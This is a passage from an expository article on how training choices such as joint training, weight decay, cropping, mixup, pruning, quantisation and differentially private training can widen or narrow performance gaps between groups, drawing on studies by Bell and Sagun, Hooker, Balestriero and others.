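The factor was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller convolutional network. If these margins are standard errors, ResNet-18's factor is about 1.6 standard errors above 1, which is modest evidence that it amplifies gaps. The evidence that the two architectures differ is stronger, since their factors are nearly three standard errors apart.

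LeNet had a low factor, but like the other simple models in the comparison, it also had poor average accuracy. Bell and Sagun suggest that such models may be too simple to learn the task well for any group. Across all the models tested, the more accurate ones tended to have higher factors. These included two pretrained networks, one trained on a billion Instagram images. A developer who picks the most accurate model may therefore also pick one that amplifies gaps more.

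### Width, stopping time and penalties

Bell and Sagun then varied the training of ResNet-18. Widening the network, which gives each layer more units, quickly brought the amplification factor down to almost 1, even though among different architectures, the more accurate ones had amplified more.

Developers often stop training early to keep a network from overfitting, which means fitting accidental details of the training examples. Here the factor peaked at around 1.2 early in training, then settled just above 1, so stopping near the peak would have left a larger gap. This supports Hooker's argument that early stopping can harm some groups. The final value is lower than the 1.19 from the architecture comparison, but within that figure's margin of error.

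*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that the group a linear classifier favours can change during training, sometimes more than once. The paper also reports such switches in small neural networks. In one experiment with handwritten digits, the network at first did better on a group with brighter images, which made up only 10% of the data, but later did better on the larger group. Early stopping could therefore favour either group, depending on the data and when training stops.

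Changing the amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made almost no difference to amplification. Bell and Sagun had expected more weight decay to increase amplification because it is a form of regularisation. They suggest that its effect may depend on the model and dataset, and call for more research.

A penalty on the network's gradients did have an effect. It adds the following term to the loss:

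10 × (*g* − *C*)²,

where *g* measures how sharply the output changes when the input changes slightly, and *C* is a target the developer sets. A low target favours simpler functions and a high one more complex functions. The factor fell below 1 for every target they tried. Bell and Sagun suggest that the penalty might counteract simplicity bias, but this explanation fits only the high targets. Low targets should have strengthened the bias, and they reduced amplification too. As with LeNet, a developer would also need to check what the penalty does to accuracy in each group.

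### Faces and household objects

Bell and Sagun ran a test with FairFace, a collection of 97,698 face photographs labelled with the age and race that annotators perceived. They gave every racial group the same number of photographs and the same age distribution, then trained ResNet-18 from scratch to place each face in one of nine age brackets.

The network performed worst on faces that annotators had labelled Black. Joint training widened the gap between this group and the others in all but one comparison. When Bell and Sagun instead compared each group with faces labelled white, joint training always narrowed the gap. If both sets of comparisons measure the size of the gap, the exception must be the gap between faces labelled Black and those labelled white, the only pair in both sets. The effect of joint training on a group's disadvantage can therefore depend on the comparison group.

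Their other case used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday objects from homes around the world. They divided the homes into four income groups with equal numbers of images, and trained a small classifier on top of a network pretrained on ImageNet. Joint training widened the gap between the poorest homes and each of the other groups, but slightly narrowed the gaps between the richest homes and the two middle groups.

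The Dollar Street evidence is weaker because the income groups had different mixes of objects. ImageNet also contains few pictures from some parts of the world, which may explain why the pretrained network does worse on pictures from poorer homes. Bell and Sagun argue that this shortage cannot explain amplification, presumably because the separate and joint models used the same pretrained network.

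### Why a dataset audit cannot predict the harder group

A dataset audit can count the people in each group and compare their labels, but it does not show which patterns a particular network will learn easily. FairFace would have passed such an audit after Bell and Sagun balanced it, yet the trained network still had a gap between groups.

Bell and Sagun tested whether the distance between two classes' average images predicts how well models tell the classes apart. Across all pairs of CIFAR-100 classes and about ten models, this distance explained only about 6% of the variance in accuracy. For some pairs, greater distance went with lower accuracy.

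However, this shows only that one crude measure fails. The models partly agreed on which pairs were hard, so part of the difficulty lies in the data. Jain and colleagues could predict which group their networks would favour from the brightness and number of its images. But the ranking of difficulty also varied between models, sometimes considerably. Until someone finds a much better measure, the practical way to learn which group a network will do worse on is to train it and test it.

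### More data for the harder group

Bell and Sagun tried two remedies on FairFace. They first added back the Black-labelled photographs they had left out when balancing the data, which gave that group about 1.6 times as many images as any other. This clearly reduced the gaps. They then returned to the balanced data and drew each Black-labelled photograph twice as often during training, which reduced the gaps less. They present both remedies as candidates for further study.

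A theory of learning as compression may help to explain why new examples work better than repeated ones. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add up the information needed to describe a rule and to correct its predictions. Suppose a simple shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per example to correct, while a better but more complicated rule takes 1,000 bits and 0.1 bits per example. The shortcut needs fewer bits in total up to 2,250 examples, and the better rule needs fewer beyond that. Repeating old examples adds no new evidence for the more complicated rule. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple features to complex ones in the predicted order.

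Later experiments also cast doubt on repeating examples. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (Pukowski and Osmani, 2025) studied accuracy gaps between classes of images in balanced data. ResNet-18 recognised 95% of motorcycles in CIFAR-100 but only 51% of boys. Repeating examples from the harder classes barely helped. Adding images from an image generator cut the average gap between easy and hard classes from 16.5 to 13.8 percentage points, and choosing the hardest generated images gave nearly twice the benefit of choosing at random. These gaps were between classes of images, so the results may not carry over directly to gaps between groups of people who share the same task.

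Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, tested groups of people using a larger pretrained network, ResNet-50. They varied the proportions of men and women in the training data while keeping the labels balanced. For recognising blond hair in CelebA, the network performed worse for men when trained on equal numbers of men and women. The best mix was 80% men and 20% women, which narrowed the gap by 3.4 points and slightly raised overall accuracy. For finding lung opacities on chest X-rays, where the gap was already small, the best mix was 40% men and 60% women.

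They also combined the predictions of up to 20 networks that differed only in the randomness of their training. In CelebA, with the 80–20 mix, this raised accuracy by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 for women, which narrowed the gap. The results of Claucich and colleagues show that equal numbers from each group can be the wrong target for a pretrained network too, but they do not show whether ResNet-50 amplifies gaps, because difficulty was judged by the gap in a jointly trained model.

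### How this differs from a spurious correlation

A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but has no causal basis. In CelebA, 94% of the people labelled blond are women, so a network can use signs of gender to predict hair colour. Bell and Sagun's CIFAR-100 task had no such link between group and label, but the network still did worse on one group because that group's pattern was harder to learn.

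The two problems are harder to tell apart in real data. Balancing the ages within each racial group removes any link between recorded race and age, but a network may still use a shortcut that isn't labelled in the data, such as the background or lighting, and that works better for some groups than for others. Bell and Sagun accept that separating difficulty from other sources of bias may be hard in practice.

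The two problems can also respond differently to the size of the network. A network is *overparameterised* when it has more than enough weights to fit every training example. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair, and weighted the loss so that each combination of gender and hair colour counted equally. The narrowest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group. This worst-group error rose above 60% for large networks that fitted all the training data, even though their average error was lower.

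Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that large networks tend towards solutions that require less memorisation. Suppose gender correctly predicts hair colour in 990 of 1,000 photographs, while the visible hair does so in only 950 because of poor lighting. A large network can fit every photograph by using gender and memorising 10 exceptions, or by using hair and memorising 50. The first solution needs less memorisation but fails on new people who are exceptions. A small network cannot memorise the exceptions, which carry a lot of weight in the loss, so it has to rely on hair. If half the photographs were exceptions, a network that used gender would have to memorise 500 of them, and using hair would need less memorisation. In simulations with balanced groups, larger models had the lowest worst-group error. Bell and Sagun similarly found that widening a network reduced amplification on balanced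 data.

Whether larger models harm the worst group also depends on whether the loss gives extra weight to small groups. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and language models without this extra weight. Larger models never did noticeably worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained models did better on two of the four tasks. This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues, who found that without the extra weight, worst-group error was high at every model size.

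Ordinary testing can miss reliance on a spurious correlation because the correlation may be useful on average. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for a regression model, relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on new data from the same source as the training data.

A network that relies on a shortcut may also have learned the right features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), using photographs of birds in which most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. An ordinary network correctly classified 68.8% of its worst group, the combination of bird and background on which it was least accurate. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of each combination, raised this to 91.1%. The earlier layers already contained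 the information needed to recognise the birds, but the last layer had been giving too much weight to the background. Retraining the last layer would help a group with a harder pattern only if the network had already learned that pattern.

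## Regularisation and data augmentation

Neural networks already tend to learn simple patterns, and developers usually reinforce this tendency with weight penalties and data augmentation. They set the strength of these methods to get the best average accuracy. The methods can reduce accuracy much more for one group of people than for another, even though they make no reference to groups.

### A penalty that mentions no group

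Suppose a model predicts how strongly patients respond to a drug. Half the patients belong to group A, whose response depends on one blood marker, and half to group B, whose response depends on another. Each marker has an average of zero in its own group and is always zero in the other group. The response rises by one unit for every unit of the marker, so the true weight is 1 for both markers. The groups differ only in how much their marker varies, with a variance of 1 in group A and 0.1 in group B.

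Ridge regression predicts the response as a weighted sum of the two markers. It picks the weights that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared weights. Let λ be 0.1, and suppose there is plenty of data and no noise. If a group makes up a share *p* of the data and its marker has variance *v*, a weight of *w* gives that group an average squared error of *v*(1 − *w*)². The best weight therefore minimises

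*p* × *v* × (1 − *w*)² + λ × *w*².

At the minimum the slope is zero, so *p* × *v* × (1 − *w*) = λ × *w*, which gives

*w* = *pv* / (*pv* + λ).

The weight *w* is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for group A's marker and 0.05/0.15 = 0.33 for group B's. The model misses a share (1 − *w*)² of the variation in each group's response, or 3% in group A and 44% in group B. A given weight incurs the same penalty on either marker, but it reduces error much less on group B's.

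The absolute errors are much closer, at 0.028 and 0.044, because group B's responses vary less. If the variance in group B were 0.01, its absolute error would be 0.009, lower than group A's, even though the model would miss 91% of the variation. An auditor who compared only squared errors would then conclude that the model favoured group B.

The formula contains *p* and *v* only as a product, so the penalty has the same effect on a rare group as on a group with a faint signal. A group with a variance of 1 that made up 5% of the data would also get a weight of 0.33. The markers' scale also affects the result. If the developer first rescaled both markers to have a variance of 1 across the whole dataset, the model would miss 0.8% of the variation in each group.

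Training a separate model for each group, with the same penalty, gives the following errors:

| Training | Share missed, A and B | Squared error, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 2.8%, 44.4% | 0.028, 0.044 |
| Separate | 0.8%, 25.0% | 0.008, 0.025 |

The amplification factor (the joint gap divided by the separate gap) is 1.7 for the share missed and 1.0 for the squared error. Whether joint training amplifies the gap therefore depends on the measure, even in a model with two weights.

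### A theory that includes model size

Real data are limited and noisy, and groups usually share features. Subramonian, Bell, Sagun and Dohmatob model all three conditions in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*. In their model, each group has its own share of the data, pattern of variation in the features, true weights and amount of label noise. The features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

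The predictor is ridge regression with *random projections*. It mixes the features into *m* random combinations, then fits a penalised weight to each. This amounts to a neural network with one hidden layer of *m* linear units, in which only the output weights are trained. The value of *m* sets the size of the model.

The main theorem gives each group's test error as

error for group *s* ≈ *B*ₛ + *V*ₛ,

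where *B*ₛ is error that would remain without label noise, and *V*ₛ is error due to that noise. For a jointly trained model, *V*ₛ includes a contribution from the noise in both groups, so badly labelled data from one group can harm the other. Both terms come from solving six linked equations, usually by computer. Letting one group's share approach 1 gives the error of a model trained on that group alone, so the theory also predicts the amplification factor. The theorem describes the limit in which the numbers of examples, features and combinations all grow in proportion, but its predictions closely matched simulations with as few as 400 examples.

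With almost no regularisation penalty, the effect of model size depends on whether there are more features than training examples. If there are, amplification peaks when the model size *m* equals the number of examples, which is about where the model can first fit all of them, and stays above 1 for larger models. If there are fewer features than examples, the joint model's gap shrinks as the model grows but levels off above zero. Large models amplify most when the number of features nearly equals the number of examples.

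Subramonian and colleagues then varied the penalty, with three features for every four examples. A heavy penalty brought the factor close to 1 for every model size, because every model then predicted roughly zero for everyone. As the penalty was weakened, the factor rose above 1 and levelled off in models with more combinations than examples, and fell below 1 in smaller models. It fell and then rose only in models with about as many combinations as examples, so an intermediate penalty was best for those. They say only that there "may be" an optimal penalty.

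The factor can be misleading when the separate gap is small. In one case with equal-sized groups and no penalty, the theory gives an approximate factor of *c*/|*c* − 1|, where *c* is the noise in group 2 divided by the noise in group 1. The factor rises from 2 when *c* is 2 to 11 when *c* is 1.1, although the joint gap shrinks by about half. When the noise is equal, the separate models have no gap, so the factor is infinite.

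Joint training can also reduce group bias. In a test with convolutional networks, Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave wrong labels to 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. The performance gap between the colours was much smaller when one network was trained on both than when each colour had its own, because the joint network could learn from the cleaner red digits and apply the same rule to the green ones.

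The theory has serious limits when applied to real networks. The hidden layer it models is linear and random, whereas real networks learn nonlinear features. It also needs roughly Gaussian data with no missing values. To use it, a developer must estimate each group's variation and label noise, which is hardest for small groups.

Its predictions about the penalty also seem to conflict with an experiment by Bell and Sagun, who helped develop the theory. They changed the weight decay of ResNet-18 and saw almost no effect on amplification. The predictions could still hold if ResNet-18, which had far more weights than training images, was on the plateau where weakening the penalty further changes little. ResNet-18 also rescales its signals after each convolution, so smaller weights there do not shrink its output as they would in ridge regression. But because the theory can fit either an effect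 or no effect, this experiment gives it little support. The theory also does not give developers a specific weight decay to aim for.

### How cropping makes one class resemble another

Most image networks train on random crops. The usual method picks a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of a photograph, enlarges it to full size and keeps the original label. This teaches the network to recognise objects from their parts and at different sizes, which raises average accuracy.

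A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but its label is still "car". ImageNet also has a class for wheels, so the network is trained on nearly identical pictures with two different labels. It may label photographs of wheels "car", which lowers accuracy for wheels even though the misleading crops came from car photographs.

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a range of minimum crop sizes and averaged 20 runs for each. Smaller crops raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%. The photographs stayed the same, so the training setting caused these losses.

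Balestriero and colleagues showed crops of various sizes to six pretrained networks to see why classes differed. The networks could recognise some classes from 8% of the photograph, but for others accuracy began to fall once the crop covered less than about half. The six networks largely agreed on which classes were sensitive to cropping, so averaging their predictions would not solve the problem.

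The harm can carry over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues froze their ImageNet networks and trained only a new last layer to recognise 10,000 species of plants and animals. Cropping during the original training cut accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%. A hospital that adapts a pretrained network could inherit a similar weakness from a setting that the network's original developers chose.

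Weight decay also affected classes unevenly, even though it does not alter images. Balestriero and colleagues tested whether each regulariser had improved accuracy for each class. With ResNet-50, they rejected the hypothesis of an improvement, at 95% confidence, for 4.5% of classes under cropping and 30.3% under weight decay. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, the figures were 0.1% and 78.8%. These results are consistent with Bell and Sagun's, because weight decay could help some classes and hurt others without changing the average amplification factor.

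Later experiments found the same unevenness in other datasets and with other kinds of augmentation. Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, trained networks on small pictures of clothes. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when they cropped away 10% of each picture, and was near zero when they cropped away 43%. Accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% with 36% cropped away. A vision transformer was more robust or followed a different pattern, so the effect also depends on architecture.

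Lee, Lee and Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, studied *mixup*, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. On CIFAR-100, mixup raised one network's average accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points. Recall, the share of a class's images that the network identifies correctly, rose for 76 classes and fell for 24, including a drop of 6.7 points for dolphins. Some of the smaller drops are probably noise, since each class had only 100 test images. Leaving some training images unmixed reduced the number of classes with lower recall to 18 and slightly improved average accuracy.

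### How much of the harm is label error

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, but each has only one official label. If a photograph shows a graduate in a gown and mortarboard and the label is "academic gown", a network that outputs "mortarboard" is marked wrong. Some of the reported losses in accuracy could therefore be cases where the network switched from one correct answer to another.

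Kirichenko, Ibrahim, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, checked this with corrected labels that accept every plausible answer. For each class, they compared accuracy under the strongest cropping with the best accuracy at any crop setting. With the original labels, 83 of the 1,000 classes lost more than 4 points. With the corrected labels, only 37 did, and none lost more than 11. The average loss among the 50 worst-affected classes fell from 5 points to 1. Accuracy on barn spiders, the best-known example of harm, was highest under the strongest cropping.

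Even the lower count may be too high. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a 4-point drop in a class's accuracy means only two more misclassified photographs. Comparing each class with its own best setting also makes chance variation look like a loss, because the best of several noisy results tends to be inflated by chance.

But Kirichenko and colleagues also found real mistakes. They sorted the confusions behind the largest losses into four kinds:

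| Kind of confusion | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct objects | frying pan and wok | 53% |
| Objects that often appear together | academic gown and mortarboard | 21% |
| Practically identical classes | "sunglass" and "sunglasses" | 16% |
| Unrelated objects | bath towel and pillow | 10% |

Better labels remove most of the apparent errors between identical classes, but a network that mistakes a towel for a pillow is simply wrong.

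The car-and-wheel mechanism also suggests a better remedy. Balestriero and colleagues had tried switching off cropping for the classes it harmed, but this did not help. In the later experiments, switching it off lowered average accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes from 53.9% to 43.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced cropping for the 50 classes that the network had begun to wrongly predict more often, such as "car". Accuracy on the affected classes rose to 56.3%, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Milder cropping for every class would have raised accuracy on the affected classes to 59.1% but lowered overall accuracy by 2.1 points.

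### From object classes to groups of people

Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, note that in this research the "group" is the label itself, so the usual criteria for comparing groups of people do not apply. The car-and-wheel conflict depends on this, because cropping a photograph of a car can produce a picture that belongs in another class. Men and women with pneumonia share the same label, so making a man's X-ray look more like a woman's does not by itself make its label wrong.

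Cropping can still remove the evidence for a label more often in one group than in another. Suppose a disease usually shows near the centre of the lung in younger patients and near the edge in older ones. Small crops would cut out the sign more often in older patients, leaving healthy-looking tissue labelled "ill". The network would then have fewer useful examples of the disease in older patients, even if the dataset contained equal numbers from each age group. This could plausibly cause a gap between groups, but none of the cropping experiments above tested it.

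The problem of choosing one strength for everyone applies more directly to groups of people. Balestriero and colleagues calculated that average accuracy on ImageNet would rise from 77.1% to 79.4% if each class used its best crop setting. Picking the settings after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit, but the same conflict can arise whenever groups of people need different amounts of regularisation. Jiang and colleagues argue that maximising an average generally leads to uneven performance across classes, and that augmentation is only one cause.

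Studies of people have mostly tested other kinds of augmentation, and the results are fairly encouraging. In *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024), ordinary mixup on tabular data made predicted probabilities more reliable across many minority groups. Fair Mixup, a version designed to reduce bias, did not work well across multiple groups.

Medical researchers have also added artificial images of underrepresented patients. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) describes adding 40,000 artificial scan images, balanced by sex and age, to 40,000 real ones. The measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. A model trained on all 58,499 real images scored 0.17 for the worst-served of ten groups and averaged 0.78 over the groups. Training on the mixed set raised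 the worst score to 0.31, which is still poor, and the average to 0.85. Balancing the real images alone raised the worst score only to 0.20 and lowered the average to 0.73.

*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) reports tests of models trained with chest X-rays edited to look as they might if, for example, the patient were of the other sex. The model trained without edited images often had the largest gap between its best- and worst-served groups. However, one editing method did much less than the others to narrow the gap between age groups, which the researchers had not tried to balance. These methods change who appears in the training data, so we can infer little from their success about whether cropping or mixup is safe.

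### Treatment effects that are right only on average

Regularisation can also distort estimates of how much a treatment helps different people. A *treatment effect* is the difference between a person's outcome with a treatment and without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers train models on data from randomised experiments to predict the effect from personal characteristics. They often average these predictions to estimate the effect for a group.

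Suppose a treatment raises a health score by 10 points in group A, which makes up 90% of patients, and by 2 points in group B. The overall average is 9.2. A regularised model that pulls both estimates halfway towards this average predicts 9.6 for group A and 5.6 for group B. Its average prediction is still 9.2, but its estimate for group B is nearly three times the true benefit.

Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, define group bias as

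average effect predicted for the group − average effect measured in the group.

The second term comes from comparing treated and untreated members of the group in a randomised experiment. An outside auditor can therefore calculate the bias from the model's predictions and the experimental data, without access to the model's weights. Adding group membership to the model's inputs is not guaranteed to remove the bias, because regularisation may also shrink that input's effect or drop it.

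They tested the method on an experiment at the travel company Booking.com with 18.5 million user sessions in each arm. Half the sessions offered a free benefit for completing a hotel booking. An existing model had predicted how much the offer would raise each user's chance of booking. Its average predictions varied much less between countries than the measured effects did. The model's estimated bias was within one standard deviation of zero for the five largest countries, which supplied over 75% of the data, but ranged from about −2 to more than +4 among the smallest. Measured effects are noisier in small countries, so part of that wider range would appear even with a perfect model.

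This noise also complicates repairs. Subtracting the whole estimated bias from a country's predictions can add error if the estimate is imprecise. Persson and colleagues instead subtract a fraction of it, ideally

*b*² / (*b*² + σ²),

where *b* is the true bias and σ is the standard error of its estimate. For a bias of 2, the fraction is 80% if the standard error is 1, but only 20% if it is 4. In practice they have to estimate both quantities. At Booking.com, full subtraction made the most extreme negative bias worse by nearly one standard deviation, which the more cautious corrections avoided.

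An auditor can also make an unbiased model look biased by averaging relative effects incorrectly. Suppose an offer doubles the chance of booking from 1% to 2% for half of a group and leaves it at 10% for the rest. The average of the individual ratios is 1.5, but the group's overall rate rises only from 5.5% to 6%, a ratio of 1.09. Even a perfect model would look badly biased unless the auditor weighted each person's ratio by their initial chance of booking.

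The Booking.com model used decision trees rather than a neural network, but regularisation can pull predictions towards an average in both. Persson and colleagues attribute the narrow range of the model's predictions to regularisation and to training on pooled data from all countries. Their experiment tested only one trained model, so it cannot separate the effects of the two. Separating them would require retraining the model on the same data with weaker regularisation and measuring the bias again.

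## Compression and privacy-preserving training

Developers compress neural networks to make them run faster or fit on a phone, and some change the training procedure to protect the privacy of people in the data. Compression often has little effect on overall accuracy, while privacy protection tends to reduce it more. Either can reduce accuracy much more for some groups than for others. Early experiments suggested that rare groups lose the most accuracy, but later work has found many exceptions.

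### How pruning and quantisation work

*Pruning* sets some of a network's weights to zero. The usual method removes the weights closest to zero, because they tend to affect the output least. *Quantisation* rounds each weight to a value from a short list. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values, and a 4-bit weight only 16.

The earlier ridge regression example shows why pruning might harm a rare group. That model had a weight of 0.83 on group A's blood marker and 0.33 on group B's. If the developer prunes one of the two weights, it will be the smaller one, group B's. The model then misses all the variation in group B's responses instead of 44% of it, while its predictions for group A stay the same. Pruning group B's weight is still the better choice for the average patient, because it raises the average squared error from 0.036 to 0.064, whereas pruning group A's would raise it to 0.52.

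A weight used only for a rare group would have been small too. But real networks use most weights for many patterns at once, so a small weight isn't necessarily specific to a rare group.

The effect of rounding is less predictable. If the allowed values are multiples of 0.5, the two weights become 1 and 0.5. Both are closer to the true value of 1 than before, so the model improves for both groups. If only whole numbers are allowed, the weights become 1 and 0, and group B loses its weight, as it did under pruning.

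### A pruned face classifier

Hooker and colleagues pruned networks that classify celebrities in photographs as blond or not blond. They removed weights gradually during training so that the remaining weights could adjust, and trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to average out the effect of the random seed. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the false positive rate, the share of people without blond hair whom the network labels blond, rose by 49.5% in relative terms for men and by 6.3% for women.

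Relative increases can look dramatic when the starting rate is low. The absolute rates, averaged over 10 networks, are less one-sided:

| Measure | Men, before and after | Women, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.93%, 1.39% | 4.12%, 4.39% | 3.19, 3.00 points |
| False negative rate | 62.65%, 67.92% | 19.09%, 26.78% | 43.56, 41.14 points |
| Overall error | 2.37%, 2.95% | 7.15%, 8.92% | 4.78, 5.97 points |

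The false positive rate rose by 0.46 percentage points for men and 0.27 for women. The false negative rate rose more for women, by 7.69 points compared with 5.27 for men.

The gap between the sexes narrowed slightly on both of these measures but widened for overall error. The published rates imply that about 20% of the women in the test images were blond, compared with 2% of the men, so missing more blond people raised the women's overall error rate much more than the men's.

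Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression consistently amplifies the disparate treatment of underrepresented groups. Their results by sex do not support such a general claim, but their results by age fit it better, because older people, the smaller group, had larger increases on all three measures. The false positive rate rose by 1.14 points for older people, compared with 0.08 for young people, and it doubled among older men, from 1.12% to 2.25%. The figures for young and older women do not help test the claim, because they repeat the figures for all young and all older people, apparently by mistake.

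### Finding the affected people without group labels

For datasets without group labels, Hooker and colleagues propose comparing the outputs of compressed and uncompressed networks. They flag an image for a person to inspect if the label given by most of the 30 compressed networks differs from the label given by most of the 30 uncompressed networks. With 95% pruning they flagged 5,057 images, compared with 638 at 50% pruning and just over 400 with 8-bit quantisation.

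A second version ranks every image by how much the votes change. Suppose 28 uncompressed networks label a photograph "blond" and 2 do not, while the compressed networks split 18 to 12. The majority label is the same, so the first version ignores the image. The second gives it a score of

|28 − 18| + |2 − 12| = 20,

and the reviewer starts with the highest scores. Rare attributes turned up among the high-scoring images more often than in the dataset as a whole. One ranking can therefore point a reviewer to several affected groups, including combinations such as older men, without labels for any of them.

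The method flags images on which the ordinary and compressed networks disagree, so it cannot find a gap that existed before compression. Ordinary networks already missed 63% of blond men, and the method does not flag the images that compressed networks also get wrong. It also selects individual images rather than groups, so the reviewer still has to notice what the images have in common. Slice discovery methods try to automate this step.

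Some disagreement between compressed and uncompressed networks is also due to chance. Even 30% pruning, which did not reduce accuracy, changed the majority label for 555 images. If the networks are split almost evenly on an image, retraining them without any pruning could change the majority too. Comparing two sets of uncompressed networks would show how often that happens. These comparisons require training dozens of networks, which few outside auditors can do.

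### Opposite shifts in language models

Language models are so large that developers routinely compress them after training. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion weights each. One of their tests was WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, each named by occupation. The bias score is the share of items on which the model prefers the stereotypical answer, such as taking "she" to mean the nurse rather than the doctor.

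An overall bias score can stay the same while the scores for individual groups move in opposite directions. Rounding weights to 3 bits with OmniQuant raised stereotypical preferences by about 6 points on the male items and lowered them by about 4 on the female ones, with almost no change overall. Removing 15% of a model's layers produced shifts of about +7 and −9 points.

The most extreme shifts are much less certain:

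| Compression and group | Change for the group (95% interval) | Overall change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with half its weights pruned, "secretary" | −53.1 points (−77.7 to −14.1) | −2.2 points (−9.1 to +4.2) |
| Qwen with 10% of its layers removed, Down's syndrome | +37.5 points (−17.3 to +74.4) | −1.2 points (−2.1 to −0.2) |

The interval for Down's syndrome includes zero, so the model may not have become more biased. The result for secretaries is stronger, but it shows a decrease in stereotyping. Both are also among the largest of many estimated shifts, and selecting the largest noisy estimates exaggerates the size of the effect.

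Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, help explain why shifts go both ways. They made 50 quantised versions of 10 models and compared answers to the same questions before and after quantisation. Answers that a model was very uncertain about changed 10–20% of the time, while confident ones mostly changed less than 2% of the time. If a model gives a biased answer a probability of 51% and an unbiased one 49%, a small rounding error can reverse the order, and it can just as easily turn an unbiased answer into a biased one. On one test, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall score showed no significant change. That figure may be too high, because the program that judged the responses often reported changes in bias that were not there.

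On questions that the given facts do not settle, the average change across all quantised models was −1.1 points for short people and +1.6 for men. In individual models, the changes reached −14.1 and +18.6. These two extremes come from models of very different sizes, although Hua and colleagues describe the range as occurring within the same model. Among quantised versions of the larger model, the averages were −10.3 and +7.

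The amount of compression mattered more than the size of the model. With 8-bit weights, about 2% of the overall bias measures changed significantly, compared with 9–13% for the 4-bit methods. Quantisation also sometimes changed how models ranked against each other. On one test, the fifth least biased model became the least biased. An audit of the full-precision model is therefore weak evidence about the 4-bit version that people use.

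Wu and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that compression mainly harms rare cases. After mild compression, the models were still more accurate on well-known facts than on obscure ones, but their accuracy on well-known facts had fallen by a larger proportion. To use invented numbers, a drop from 50% to 40% on famous people is a loss of one fifth, while a drop from 10% to 9% on obscure people is a loss of one tenth. A second set of questions gave a less consistent pattern. These results concern facts rather than groups of people, but they indicate that rarity alone does not determine what a compressed model loses.

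### Studies that found little harm, or a benefit

Other studies found mixed effects. According to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), earlier work on images found that moderate pruning need not increase bias, although removing most of the weights led to gaps between groups. Two direct comparisons in language models found pruning riskier than quantisation. In speech models, one form of pruning reduced bias. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, increased gender bias but reduced age bias.

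*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that quantisation increased stereotyping and unfairness but made the models' output less toxic. It also describes a 2023 study by Gonçalves and Strubell in which distillation clearly reduced bias but made the models less effective. Wu and colleagues cite two studies in which moderate quantisation improved fairness.

These results do not necessarily contradict each other, because the studies used different models, compression levels and measures. Even within Hooker and colleagues' data, some gaps narrowed and others widened. The evidence supports choosing mild compression, and 8-bit quantisation in particular looks fairly safe. Nobody can predict from this evidence which group a given 4-bit or heavily pruned model will serve worse.

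Developers can also try to control bias during compression. A standard method, GPTQ, picks rounded weights that keep the network's calculations close to those of the original. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) adds a penalty for bias to that objective and reports a significantly better trade-off between fairness and performance. Such a penalty covers only the kinds of bias the developer thought to include.

### How differentially private training works

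Attackers can sometimes reconstruct training images from a model's weights, which is a serious problem if the images are medical scans. *Differential privacy* limits how much the result of training can depend on any one record. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible models,

P(D gives a model in the set) ≤ e^ε × P(D′ gives a model in the set) + δ.

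A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1, a result that has a 10% chance without your X-ray has at most about a 27% chance with it. If ε is 8, the factor e^ε is almost 3,000, so the guarantee is far weaker.

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). An ordinary optimiser averages the gradients of a batch of examples and uses the result to update the weights. DP-SGD does the following at each step:

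1. It calculates a separate gradient for each example.
2. If a gradient is longer than a fixed bound *C*, it shortens the gradient to length *C*. This is called *clipping*.
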